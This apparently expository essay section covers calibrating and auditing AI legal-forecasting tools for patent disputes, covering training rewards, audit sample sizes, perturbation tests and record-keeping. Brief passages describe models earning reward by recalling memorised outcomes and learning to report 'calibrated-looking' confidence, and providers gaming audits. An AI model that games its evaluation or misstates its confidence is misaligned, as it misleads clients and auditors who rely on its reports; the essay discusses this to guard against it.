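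Tan and colleagues also show how safe rewards relate to confidence targets. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the target, and you average its score over all possible targets. Weighting each target t by 2(1 − t), which favors low targets, gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Weighting all targets equally gives another safe reward, which penalizes wrong answers more heavily when the model is nearly certain. Models trained with it tended to be less overconfident. It may suit launch decisions, where the worst mistakes are confident clearances that turn out to be wrong.

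### Outcomes that depend partly on chance

Unlike the answer to a school mathematics problem, the outcome of a patent dispute can differ between nearly identical cases. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested training on outcomes that vary in this way, using biology experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was a proper scoring rule, but a popular training algorithm called GRPO still produced a calibration error of 0.29.

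Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm, has a model answer the same question several times, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. This division can make the model overconfident. If most of its forecasts are near 80%, their rewards differ widely when the unlikely outcome occurs, so dividing by the spread shrinks the large penalties that should restrain overconfidence. In a simulation, GRPO pushed forecasts to 1% or 99%. Training without the division gave a calibration error of 0.04.

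Accuracy was about the same with and without the division (67% to 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Anyone training a model on court results should check for this division.

### Describing the reward in a prompt

Many legal providers rent their model from another company and can't change its training, but they can still describe a reward in the prompt. Zong and colleagues did this in I-CALM, the points-based prompt described earlier, and also asked the model for a confidence figure.

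The researchers scored how well models chose which answers to withhold, taking the share of wrong answers they withheld minus the share of right answers they withheld. Averaged over three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher than withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence, although the simpler method was slightly better for GPT-5 mini. The announced points had the largest effect, and asking models for their confidence kept them from declining too often. When told only that it could say "I don't know", Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions.

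The tests of I-CALM used factual questions with known answers, and the method doesn't teach a model anything about patents. A provider could try it on the parts of an opinion about what a document says, such as whether a paragraph discloses a filter.

### How decision models learn from outcomes

TypeSafe says it trained Jev, the decision model described earlier, with a method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, note that the company has not disclosed the reward or the training data. In an open version of the method, described in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), the model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. It scores 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its reward is that score minus the probability it gave the option.

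Suppose the model assigns "not liable" a probability of 66% and chooses it as its answer. It gains 0.34 if the answer is right and loses 0.66 if it is wrong. If the answer is right 66% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out, and training does not change the probability on average. If the model had assigned it 90% and it was still right only 66% of the time, the model would lose 0.24 on average, and training would lower the probability.

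The general proof takes one line. Write p for the probability of each option, c for its result (1 or 0), and ∇ for the change in the model's settings that raises a quantity fastest. The average update is

Σ p(c − p)∇log p = Σ (c − p)∇p = −½∇Σ(p − c)²

The last expression is half the update that would lower the Brier score. *Bongard* (2026), a decision model that learns from the results of actions in simulated environments, relies on the same property to settle on true probabilities instead of certainty.

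This method is most useful when a developer sees only the result of the option the model chose. A court judgment shows whether the company was liable regardless of what the model predicted, so a provider could also train directly on the results. *SanSi* (2026) compared the two approaches on another decision model. Learning from rewards lowered the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.076, but the model then gave firm answers to 21.6% of the unanswerable questions, up from 17.5%. In patent work, where clients often leave out facts, the extra firm answers could outweigh the better calibration.

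A trained model's confidence can also become miscalibrated if the provider picks the most confident of several analyses. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check answers. Answers it gave 80% to 90% confidence were right 92% of the time. When they used it to pick the best of 32 answers, the selected answers in that confidence range were right only 78% of the time, because picking the highest score also favors answers whose scores are too high. Recalibrating on the selected answers brought the calibration gap to within 2.7 points. A provider should therefore calibrate confidence after any selection, using the opinions that reach clients.

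### What to use as the right answer in a patent case

All these rewards depend on comparing the forecast with a result. In patent disputes, results come from three main sources, each covering a different group of cases.

| Source | What it measures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | Whether a judge or jury found the company liable | Omits settled cases and products nobody sued over |
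| Board decisions | Whether a challenger proved a claim unpatentable before the Board | Covers only petitions that the patent office accepted, and not infringement |
| Expert panels | What patent attorneys think a court would decide | Repeats attorneys' own errors |

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for forecasts that match the cases in its training data. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, owners won 75% of their lawsuits although only 10% of the products infringed. A model trained on those lawsuits would learn to put the chance of infringement at about 75%, which is accurate for products that owners sue over but far too high for an engineer's new product. The provider could correct this by giving more weight to lawsuits the owners lost, but it would need to know how many harmless products owners never sued over, which nobody counts.

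Court judgments are also scarce. The Patexia count described earlier was 1,270 in about five and a half years, while Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions. Treating settlements as wins or losses would add cases but also errors, since a company may pay a small sum just to avoid legal fees.

The Board explains its reasoning in its decisions, which makes them a good source on prior art. But the Board requires less proof of invalidity than a court does, so a model trained on its decisions would overstate a challenger's chances in court.

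An expert panel is the only one of the three sources that covers the typical client, because it can assess products that nobody has sued over. Several attorneys should judge each product separately, without knowing who is asking. The provider should keep their individual votes, because a majority verdict doesn't show whether they split 4–2 or all agreed. Gao and colleagues used a language task with 100 human labels per item. They trained a model on one label drawn at random each time, which teaches the model how the labels were split.

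A panel's split measures how much attorneys disagree, and they can all be wrong. The provider should include disputes that courts have already decided but the panel doesn't recognize, measure how far the panel's votes were from the courts' decisions, and correct the other labels accordingly.

### Labels for each issue

A provider can get more training data from each decision by separately labeling which reading of a term the judge adopted, whether the product met each element, and whether a document disclosed a feature. The coffee machine calculation uses estimates of these same issues. Separate labels also let the provider use some cases that settle, because judges often construe disputed terms before the parties reach a settlement.

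A judge who finds one element of a claim absent may never discuss the others, so the provider should mark those as unknown, not as present. Juries usually give a verdict on the whole claim, which can't be used to train the estimates for individual elements but can be used to test the combined probability.

### Splitting the cases by date

If a model read a decision during its original training, it could recall the result and earn the reward for high confidence without analyzing the case. It might then carry that confidence over to new disputes. The safest training cases were decided after the model's original data ends, and the test cases should be later still. Disputes over the same patent should all be in the training set or all in the test set. Zhuang and colleagues took a similar precaution by removing training examples that came from the same source as a test question.

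This leaves perhaps a few hundred court judgments and a few hundred Board decisions a year. Masking the names in older cases, as Demir did to check for memorized case law, would make more of them usable. But a distinctive patent claim can identify a case even without names.

Older labels can also reflect outdated law. A willfulness ruling from before *Halo* applies the wrong test, and petition results from before 2025 come from a period when the patent office refused far fewer petitions. But a factual finding, such as that a document disclosed a pump, is still valid. The provider should record the date, forum and legal test for each label, and whether a higher court reversed the decision, so that it can remove only the labels affected by a change in the law.

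### Paired cases

AI forecasts may favor whichever side asks for them. To train against this, a provider can give the model the same patent, product and documents twice, asking it to advise the manufacturer the first time and the patent owner the second. The model should estimate the same chance of liability both times.

The Brier score already penalizes a difference between two forecasts of the same result. If the forecasts are m + d and m − d and the result is y, their average squared error is (m − y)² + d². But with forecasts of 25% for the manufacturer and 45% for the owner, d² is only 0.01, so the provider may need a separate, larger penalty for the gap.

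A model could pass this test by ignoring the facts, so training also needs pairs in which changing one fact should change the answer, such as moving the coffee machine's filter from the lid to the spout. Zhuang and colleagues built a test of such pairs from rule-based decisions, such as whether a policy allows a data export, and counted a pair as passed only if the model got both cases right. Their largest model passed 86.9% of the pairs.

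### Side effects

With so few patent outcomes to learn from, a model may give nearly the same forecast every time, like the calibrated but uninformative system described earlier. Issue-level labels would provide more training data. Measuring discrimination (how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes) separately from calibration would reveal whether the forecasts are uninformative.

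Training can also make a model decline to answer too often. Confidence targets, like the referral threshold, suit statements about documents, while the Brier score is better for forecasts of court decisions. Tan and colleagues leave open how to score "not enough information". For patents, that answer should count as right when the provider has removed a drawing that would settle the question, and wrong when the drawing is included.

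Finally, a model may learn to base its confidence on the style of its training documents. Judges write their opinions after deciding, so even the summary of the facts can contain hints about who won. A model trained on such summaries would look well calibrated when tested on them, but not when it had to work from an engineer's notes. The provider should train it on documents from before the decision, such as the patent, the product drawings and both sides' claim charts.

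Attorneys' opinions carry a similar risk, because their confident wording may reflect what the client wanted to hear. To test for this, the provider can rewrite the same analysis in a confident and a hesitant style and see whether the model's probability changes. It should repeat the test after any later training on human ratings, which could bring back the bias toward confident answers.

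## How to audit the system's confidence

A system can still be overconfident about real disputes after all of this training, so someone other than the provider should check it. A law firm, client, insurer or regulator can test the system on decided cases before relying on it, run further tests that need no court outcome, and then log its forecasts once it is in use.

### Choosing cases the model can't remember

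The auditor needs disputes that a court or the Board decided after the model's training data ends. Picking them by date is harder than it sounds. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) found this difficulty in medical research, when four models were asked to forecast whether 675 cancer drug trials would finish or stop early.

Some of the inputs revealed the outcome. When a clinical trial ends, the public registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled, which is usually low if the trial stopped early. The ratio of the two numbers predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.755, while the planned number alone was useless. Similarly, a patent's file downloaded today may include the certificate that canceled its claims, so the auditor should rebuild each file as it stood before the decision.

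The date of the official result can also be misleading, because a final judgment in March may follow a jury verdict that the trade press reported the previous October. The auditor should date each dispute by the first verdict or ruling that revealed the result.

The models also recognized many of the trials, returning the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them even when the title and number were removed. They forecast almost as well from the number and title alone as from the trial's design. An auditor can run both checks by asking the system to identify each dispute from a masked file, then to forecast the outcome from only the patent number and the parties' names. If those forecasts are about as accurate as forecasts from the full file, the test mostly measures the model's prior knowledge of the disputes.

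GPT-5.5's AUROC was 0.84 on older trials and 0.65 on 136 trials whose outcomes became final after its training data ended. The two groups contained different trials, so memorized outcomes may not explain the whole drop, but a client who saw only the first figure would expect too much of its predictions for new trials.

The auditor should also score some simple baselines on the same disputes. One is the base rate. Another could be a model that uses only superficial features of the patent, and a system that can't beat it isn't adding much legal analysis. Jang and colleagues, who built PILOT-Bench, mention a 2019 study that used metadata such as the length of the description and the number of different words in the first claim to predict whether the Board would open a trial.

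### How many cases the audit needs

Suppose the system states 80% confidence and the auditor wants to know whether it is really right only 70% of the time. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of faulting a calibrated system and requires an 80% chance of catching a miscalibrated one. The number of cases is then

n = [1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 137

The number grows quickly as the gap shrinks.

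| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 75% | 528 |
| 95% | 90% | 185 |

In all 137 cases, the system's forecast must have been about 80%. If a fifth of its forecasts are about 80%, the auditor needs 685 decided disputes, which may be more than courts and the Board together decide in a year. Rulings on the same patent also tend to go the same way, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated rulings.

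Measuring rare errors at high confidence takes even more cases. The launch decision described earlier had a threshold of 99% accuracy. To be 95% sure that a system meets it, an auditor would need 299 correct answers in a row. A system that was right 99.5% of the time would pass that test only about 22% of the time. No realistic patent audit can support a claim of 99% accuracy on infringement, but an audit of a simpler task, such as checking whether a paragraph mentions a pump, might support one.

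Small samples also mislead people who set thresholds. Suppose 57 of 60 answers above some cutoff were right, and a firm adopts the cutoff because that is 95%. The true accuracy could easily be as low as 88%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) compared ways of choosing such a cutoff for two decision models. Choosing it from the raw percentage missed the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, which accepts a cutoff only if a statistical test supports it, met the promised accuracy in all 190, although it failed in some later trials on new data. A firm should therefore set its cutoff by the lower end of the plausible range for accuracy and check it again on fresh cases.

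### What the audit should report

Even a perfectly calibrated system gets a calibration error above zero, because results vary by chance. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the real error with that of a simulated, perfectly calibrated model that gives the same confidence figures. With 100 cases spread evenly over five confidence levels near 80%, chance alone produces an error of about 0.07, so a measured error of 0.08 is almost no evidence that the system is miscalibrated.

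The audit should break down its results by legal issue. Sharma and colleagues found that the same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, so a single correction would improve some answers and worsen others. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a question's subject affected forecast quality more than the model's capacity did.

An audit should count wrong conclusions separately in each direction. On patent eligibility (whether an invention is the kind of thing that can be patented), Wang and colleagues report a fabrication rate of 72.8% for the defects that models raised, while the models missed 48.8% of the real ones. A manufacturer that relies on a fabricated defect could infringe a valid patent, and a patent owner whose opinion misses a real defect could sue on an invalid one.

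Results by country and technology matter for the same reason. Brom and Weigang set a cutoff on English requests so that Jev, the decision model described earlier, would be right on 95% of the answers it accepted. The same cutoff achieved 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional versions. A provider that has tested only US software patents has little basis for a confidence figure on a Japanese chemical patent. Where a group has too few cases at each confidence level, the auditor can combine the levels, report the average stated probability beside the share of answers that proved right, and give the margin of error.

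The audit should report high-confidence errors separately. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports how often each model was wrong when it gave its answer a probability of at least 90%. Jev was wrong on 15 of 877 such answers (1.7%) and Solar Decide on 110 of 1,017 (10.8%). Kev 4B's error rate was 3.0%, but only 199 of its 1,273 answers reached 90%, so the audit should include the number of such answers with the error rate. It should also report false abstentions, counted using the forced guesses described earlier.

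Finally, the auditor should apply the thresholds the firm will use and add up the resulting errors, weighted by the harm they do. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a missed phishing email counted as much as 20 false alarms, so the sensible rule was to flag anything with at least a 4.8% chance of being phishing. Jev was so underconfident that this rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, about half of them legitimate. A patent screening tool with the same fault would send the attorney nearly every patent, even if its top answers were mostly right.

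The decided cases still aren't typical of the products a client asks about, because owners choose whom to sue. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that the advantages of decision models depended partly on how common each answer was in use. A system that passes an audit on litigated products could therefore overstate the risk for new ones.

### Tests that need no court outcome

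An auditor can learn a lot about the system's confidence by changing one detail in a file and asking the system the same question again. The auditor only needs to know how the change should affect the answer, not how a court would rule.

| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Say that the client is the patent owner, not the manufacturer | The same chance of liability, though the advice may differ |
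| Reword the question without changing its meaning | The same chance of liability |
| Remove the most important prior-art document | A higher chance that the claim survives, with no invented substitute for the document |
| Withhold a product fact that decides a claim element | A request for the fact, or a conclusion for each possibility |
| Insert an irrelevant fact, such as the product's color | The same chance of liability |

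In the coffee machine example, the main threat to the claim on the broad reading was an older machine with a filter in its lid. Suppose that removing the document describing this machine should raise the claim's chance of surviving on that reading from 55% to 80%. The chance of liability should then rise from 34% to about 47%. If the system still answers 34%, it either wasn't using the document or had learned its contents in training.

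A system that always answered 34% would pass the tests where the answer should stay the same, so the auditor also has to run the tests where it should change. For the missing-fact test, it's best to remove one fact at a time, since models are least likely to detect a single gap. An attorney should also confirm that each rewording means the same thing, because "Could a court find infringement?" and "Would a court find infringement?" have different answers.

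Before changing anything, the auditor should repeat the same request several times. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (2026) notes that hosted models can give different outputs even at settings meant to prevent this. Only differences larger than that ordinary variation count against the system.

These tests need far fewer files than the calibration test because they compare each file with itself. If the differences between paired answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 32 files are enough to detect an average shift of 5 points. The auditor should also count how often the change moves a forecast across the firm's threshold, because large shifts in opposite directions can average out to zero.

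### What published audits have found

TypedBench is a good template for these tests, although it uses customer messages and emails instead of patents. It uses software to generate new test items and compute the correct answers from stated rules, so a model can't have memorized them. In the hardest task, the model rates a support ticket's priority from 0 to 4. The rule starts with the urgency of the problem, then adds a point if the customer is angry and another if the customer has an enterprise account. Applying it is a little like checking a product against the elements of a patent claim.

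Jev applied this rule better than the other decision models tested, but rewording the rule changed its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. On the phishing task, Jev's accuracy fell by 23 points when it was asked "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" instead of whether the message was phishing. Someone auditing a system's patent opinions should likewise ask it both whether a product infringes a patent and whether the patent leaves the company free to sell the product.

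Sharma and colleagues then deleted the line that gave the customer's account type, which left two priority levels equally likely. A good model would give each about 50%. Jev gave its preferred level 89% on average, while the models in the Kev family gave theirs between 28% and 51%. Yet Jev was generally underconfident when it had all the facts. An auditor who checked its calibration only on complete files would have called it cautious and missed its overconfidence on incomplete ones.

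Another October 2026 audit, *Beyond Answer Confidence* by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, examined what Jev's confidence reveals about gaps in its knowledge. According to Demir, it found that Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer. Brom and Weigang similarly conclude from it that good calibration on familiar tasks does not show that a model will signal missing knowledge. For patents, an auditor could therefore add a test that deletes the product description and asks whether the product infringes. The system should decline to answer, and if it gives a specific percentage instead, that is a reason to doubt its other percentages.

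Claim charts are tables, and they may need their own test. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* cites a study of decision models working from tables, where at least a third of each model's decisions changed under at least one rewrite of the table or the question. It also cites evidence that a model's decision is more likely to be wrong when its answer differs between two question formats. So a firm could use the rewording test on live matters and send an opinion to a second attorney if the answer changes.

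Results for one model are weak evidence about another. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested eight decision models as judges of other models' answers. When the researchers inserted distracting material, the items that misled one model were mostly different from those that misled the others (an average correlation of 0.11). A provider that replaces its model therefore has to repeat the irrelevant-fact test, preferably not only on the files that caused trouble before.

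Most of this evidence comes from decision models, which write no text, so systems that write whole opinions could do better or worse. The tests are cheap. Sharma and colleagues spent about $5 on roughly 150,000 requests to Jev. Most firms could afford to test 32 files with five changes each, even if a full patent analysis costs thousands of times as much per request.

### Keeping a log

Once the system is in use, the firm should record each forecast when the system makes it, because lawyers' memories of their own predictions are unreliable. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a "decision receipt" for choices made by AI agents, which records the software versions, the relevant constraints, any missing information, and the specific decision the record is for. A patent version might look like this:

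| Field | Entry for the coffee machine |
|---|---|
| Version | The model version that answered, the date and the full instructions |
| Sources | The patent, its prosecution history, the drawings and the search record |
| Missing information | No search of design patents or unpublished applications |
| System's forecasts | 60% for the broad reading, 34% for liability |
| Attorney's changes | 70% for the broad reading, so 38% for liability, with reasons |
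| Result | Open |

The log should keep both the system's probability estimate and the attorney's. If the system gives the broad reading a probability of 0.6, the attorney raises it to 0.7, and a judge later adopts that reading, the system's squared error on that issue is 0.16 and the attorney's is 0.09. A single ruling can't show whether the attorneys improve the forecasts or just push them in one direction, but a hundred would.

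The firm also needs to know what the logged number means. Brom and Weigang give the formula for Jev's separate "confidence" figure, described earlier, as (k × the top probability − 1) ÷ (k − 1), where k is the number of options. A yes-or-no answer with a probability of 80% therefore has a confidence of 0.60. If the firm logged 0.60 as the probability, it would wrongly conclude that the system was underconfident.

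### Scoring forecasts when disputes settle

Most logged forecasts will never get a final result. If a firm issues 100 conclusions a year at about 80% confidence, and one in 50 ends in a court ruling, collecting 137 results would take almost 70 years. An insurer or provider could pool logs from many firms, but it would still have to wait years for most cases, so the audit needs other evidence.

Interim rulings arrive sooner than final judgments. A claim construction order resolves the forecast of how the court will interpret "within the tank", even if no court ever rules on infringement. One order may resolve several terms, so resolved forecasts accumulate faster than judgments. However, they test only part of the analysis, because a system could predict claim construction perfectly and still combine the probabilities wrongly.

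The burden of proof is lower at the Board than in court, so an auditor can't score a forecast of a court's validity ruling against a Board decision. For Board decisions to serve as a test, the system should separately state, when it gives its opinion, the chance that the Board would find the claim unpatentable if it reached a final decision. If the patent office refuses the petition on discretionary grounds, that forecast remains unresolved.

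For everything else, the firm can get blind second opinions by picking some of the system's conclusions at random and giving the same files to an attorney who doesn't see the system's numbers. Random selection matters because attorneys who choose which conclusions to review will pick the ones that look doubtful and miss mistakes the system made with high confidence. If the system gives 34% and the attorney gives 50%, the squared gap is 0.026. If the attorney's figure were exactly right, the system's error would add that amount to its Brier score on average.

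When the system and an attorney disagree, the attorney may be wrong. Having two attorneys assess some of the same files shows how much careful people's estimates normally differ. If the two differ by 15 points on average, a 15-point gap between the system and one of them is not evidence of a fault in the system.

The auditor should count forecasts about settled disputes as open instead of guessing who would have won, and report how many forecasts are open. If 15 of 20 resolved forecasts made with 80% confidence were right and 180 are still open, the true accuracy for disputes like those 20 could be from about 51% to 91%. Accuracy on the other 180 might differ, since the disputes that reach a ruling are seldom the easiest ones.

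### How providers could game the audit

A provider that chooses its own test cases can leave out those its system gets wrong, test 20 configurations and publish the best, or have the system decline anything difficult. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the cases, fix the scoring rules before seeing any results, and report coverage (the share of cases the system answered) next to every accuracy figure. Some of the cases should stay secret, because a provider could train on any that it has seen. Public benchmarks such as PatentAgentBench, by Hu and colleagues, are useful for comparing systems, but they can't replace secret cases for long because providers can train on them.

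The safest test uses disputes that are still pending, because nobody can train a model on a ruling that doesn't exist yet. The provider submits its forecasts now, the auditor stores them, and both wait for the rulings. The Board normally has to decide a trial within a year of opening it, so validity forecasts can be scored fairly soon, while court forecasts take longer.

Training can also make a confidence figure look more reliable than it is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) warns that if developers train models to produce "calibrated-looking" confidence, the figure may become a worse guide to what the model knows. A model might learn, for instance, to report 72% because it looks more careful than 95%. The missing-fact and missing-document tests are harder to pass this way, because the figure has to change in response to what is missing.

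### When the model changes

An audit applies to one version of the system, but providers may replace a model without changing the name customers use. For example, Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that Google was now serving Gemini 3.6 Flash under that name. The log should therefore record the version the provider reports in its reply, and contracts should require notice of model changes.

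Sharma and colleagues ran the same 200 items at the start of each session with Jev and compared the answers with the last accepted run. If the answers had shifted, the researchers would not have combined results from before and after the shift. A firm could do this every week with a smaller set of claim charts. A shift would mean that the old audit no longer applied, but the firm could not tell from it whether the system had got better or worse.

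Outcome data goes out of date when the provider updates its model. If a lawsuit takes two years and the model changes every few months, the judgment can only be used to score a version that is no longer in use. Running the new version on the old files only partly solves this, because its training data may include the rulings. For a new version, the firm has to rely mainly on recent decisions, pending disputes and the tests that need no outcome. Until those results are in, the firm should treat the old calibration figures as a guess about the new version.

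Changes in the law or in the firm's clients can have the same effect. In Brom and Weigang's experiments with changing data, rechecking the cutoff in every period kept the promised accuracy more often when the model's performance was getting worse.

### Keeping records without losing privilege

The log needed for an audit also lists the company's own estimates of its legal risk. A patent owner could use it to argue willfulness, as with the saved chats described earlier.

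A company can reduce this problem by keeping two records. The first holds the full analysis, which the company's lawyers direct and store with their other confidential advice. The second holds only what scoring requires: a code number, the model version, the issue, the technology, the forecast and the result. An outside auditor or insurer sees only the second. This is safer than sharing the opinions, but a code number doesn't conceal much if the company has only three products and one lawsuit. No court appears to have ruled on such a log.

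The audit results could become evidence too. Suppose an audit showed that conclusions the system rated 90% likely were right only 60% of the time. If the company still relied on the next such conclusion to launch a product, the patent owner would use the audit to attack the company's good faith. If the company had lowered the system's estimates to match the results, it could use the same audit to show that it investigated carefully. A firm should do as much of the audit as possible on public disputes, which avoids most of the difficulty because those files contain no client secrets.

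Deleting the records isn't a safe alternative, because a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. Some judges have also added rules about AI. *5 Tribunals' Rules To Help Patent Litigators Avoid AI Disasters* (Browning, Ferrill and Garg, 2025) describes two in the Northern District of California. Judge Martínez-Olguín requires lawyers who use AI for filings to save their prompts in case they become relevant. Magistrate Judge Kang requires lawyers to save prompts to outside AI tools, as part of his rules on protecting confidential material.

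### What the rules require now

Courts and bar authorities mostly want lawyers to verify what AI systems write, and sometimes to disclose that they used one. Browning and colleagues reviewed the rules of five patent-heavy tribunals as of May 2025. Judge Martínez-Olguín requires the lead trial lawyer to certify that they personally verified AI-generated content. Judge Padin in New Jersey asks lawyers to disclose which program they used and which part of the filing it drafted. The Eastern District of Texas tells lawyers to verify everything an AI tool generates, and the US patent office warns that assuming a tool is accurate is not a reasonable inquiry. These rules concern documents filed with a court or the patent office, so they don't cover an opinion that a company reads before a launch.

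The 2026 proposals are narrower still. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The comment period closed in August, and the bar had not adopted the change when Demir wrote. In June, the Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

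None of these rules or proposals requires anyone to check how often the conclusions a system rates as 80% likely turn out to be right. A lawyer could comply with all of them and still give a client a badly overconfident forecast, as long as its citations were real. The FTC's order against DoNotPay comes closer because it requires evidence for claims of lawyer-like performance, but it binds only that company.

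It is less clear what malpractice insurers ask for and what legal AI vendors publish. A vendor's figures may also not measure what the client needs to know. According to Sharma and colleagues, TypeSafe's own evaluation compares Jev's answers with the average of two leading language models, not with the correct answers. Agreement with that average doesn't show that Jev is right, because both models could be wrong.

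Demir wants evaluations of legal AI tools to include two error rates, one for wrong picks when no authority fits and one for false abstention. Without waiting for a rule, a client could require both figures in its contract, along with calibration results for each version and the number of cases behind them. An insurer could ask for the same figures before it covers a firm's AI-assisted opinions, and charge more if the firm has none.
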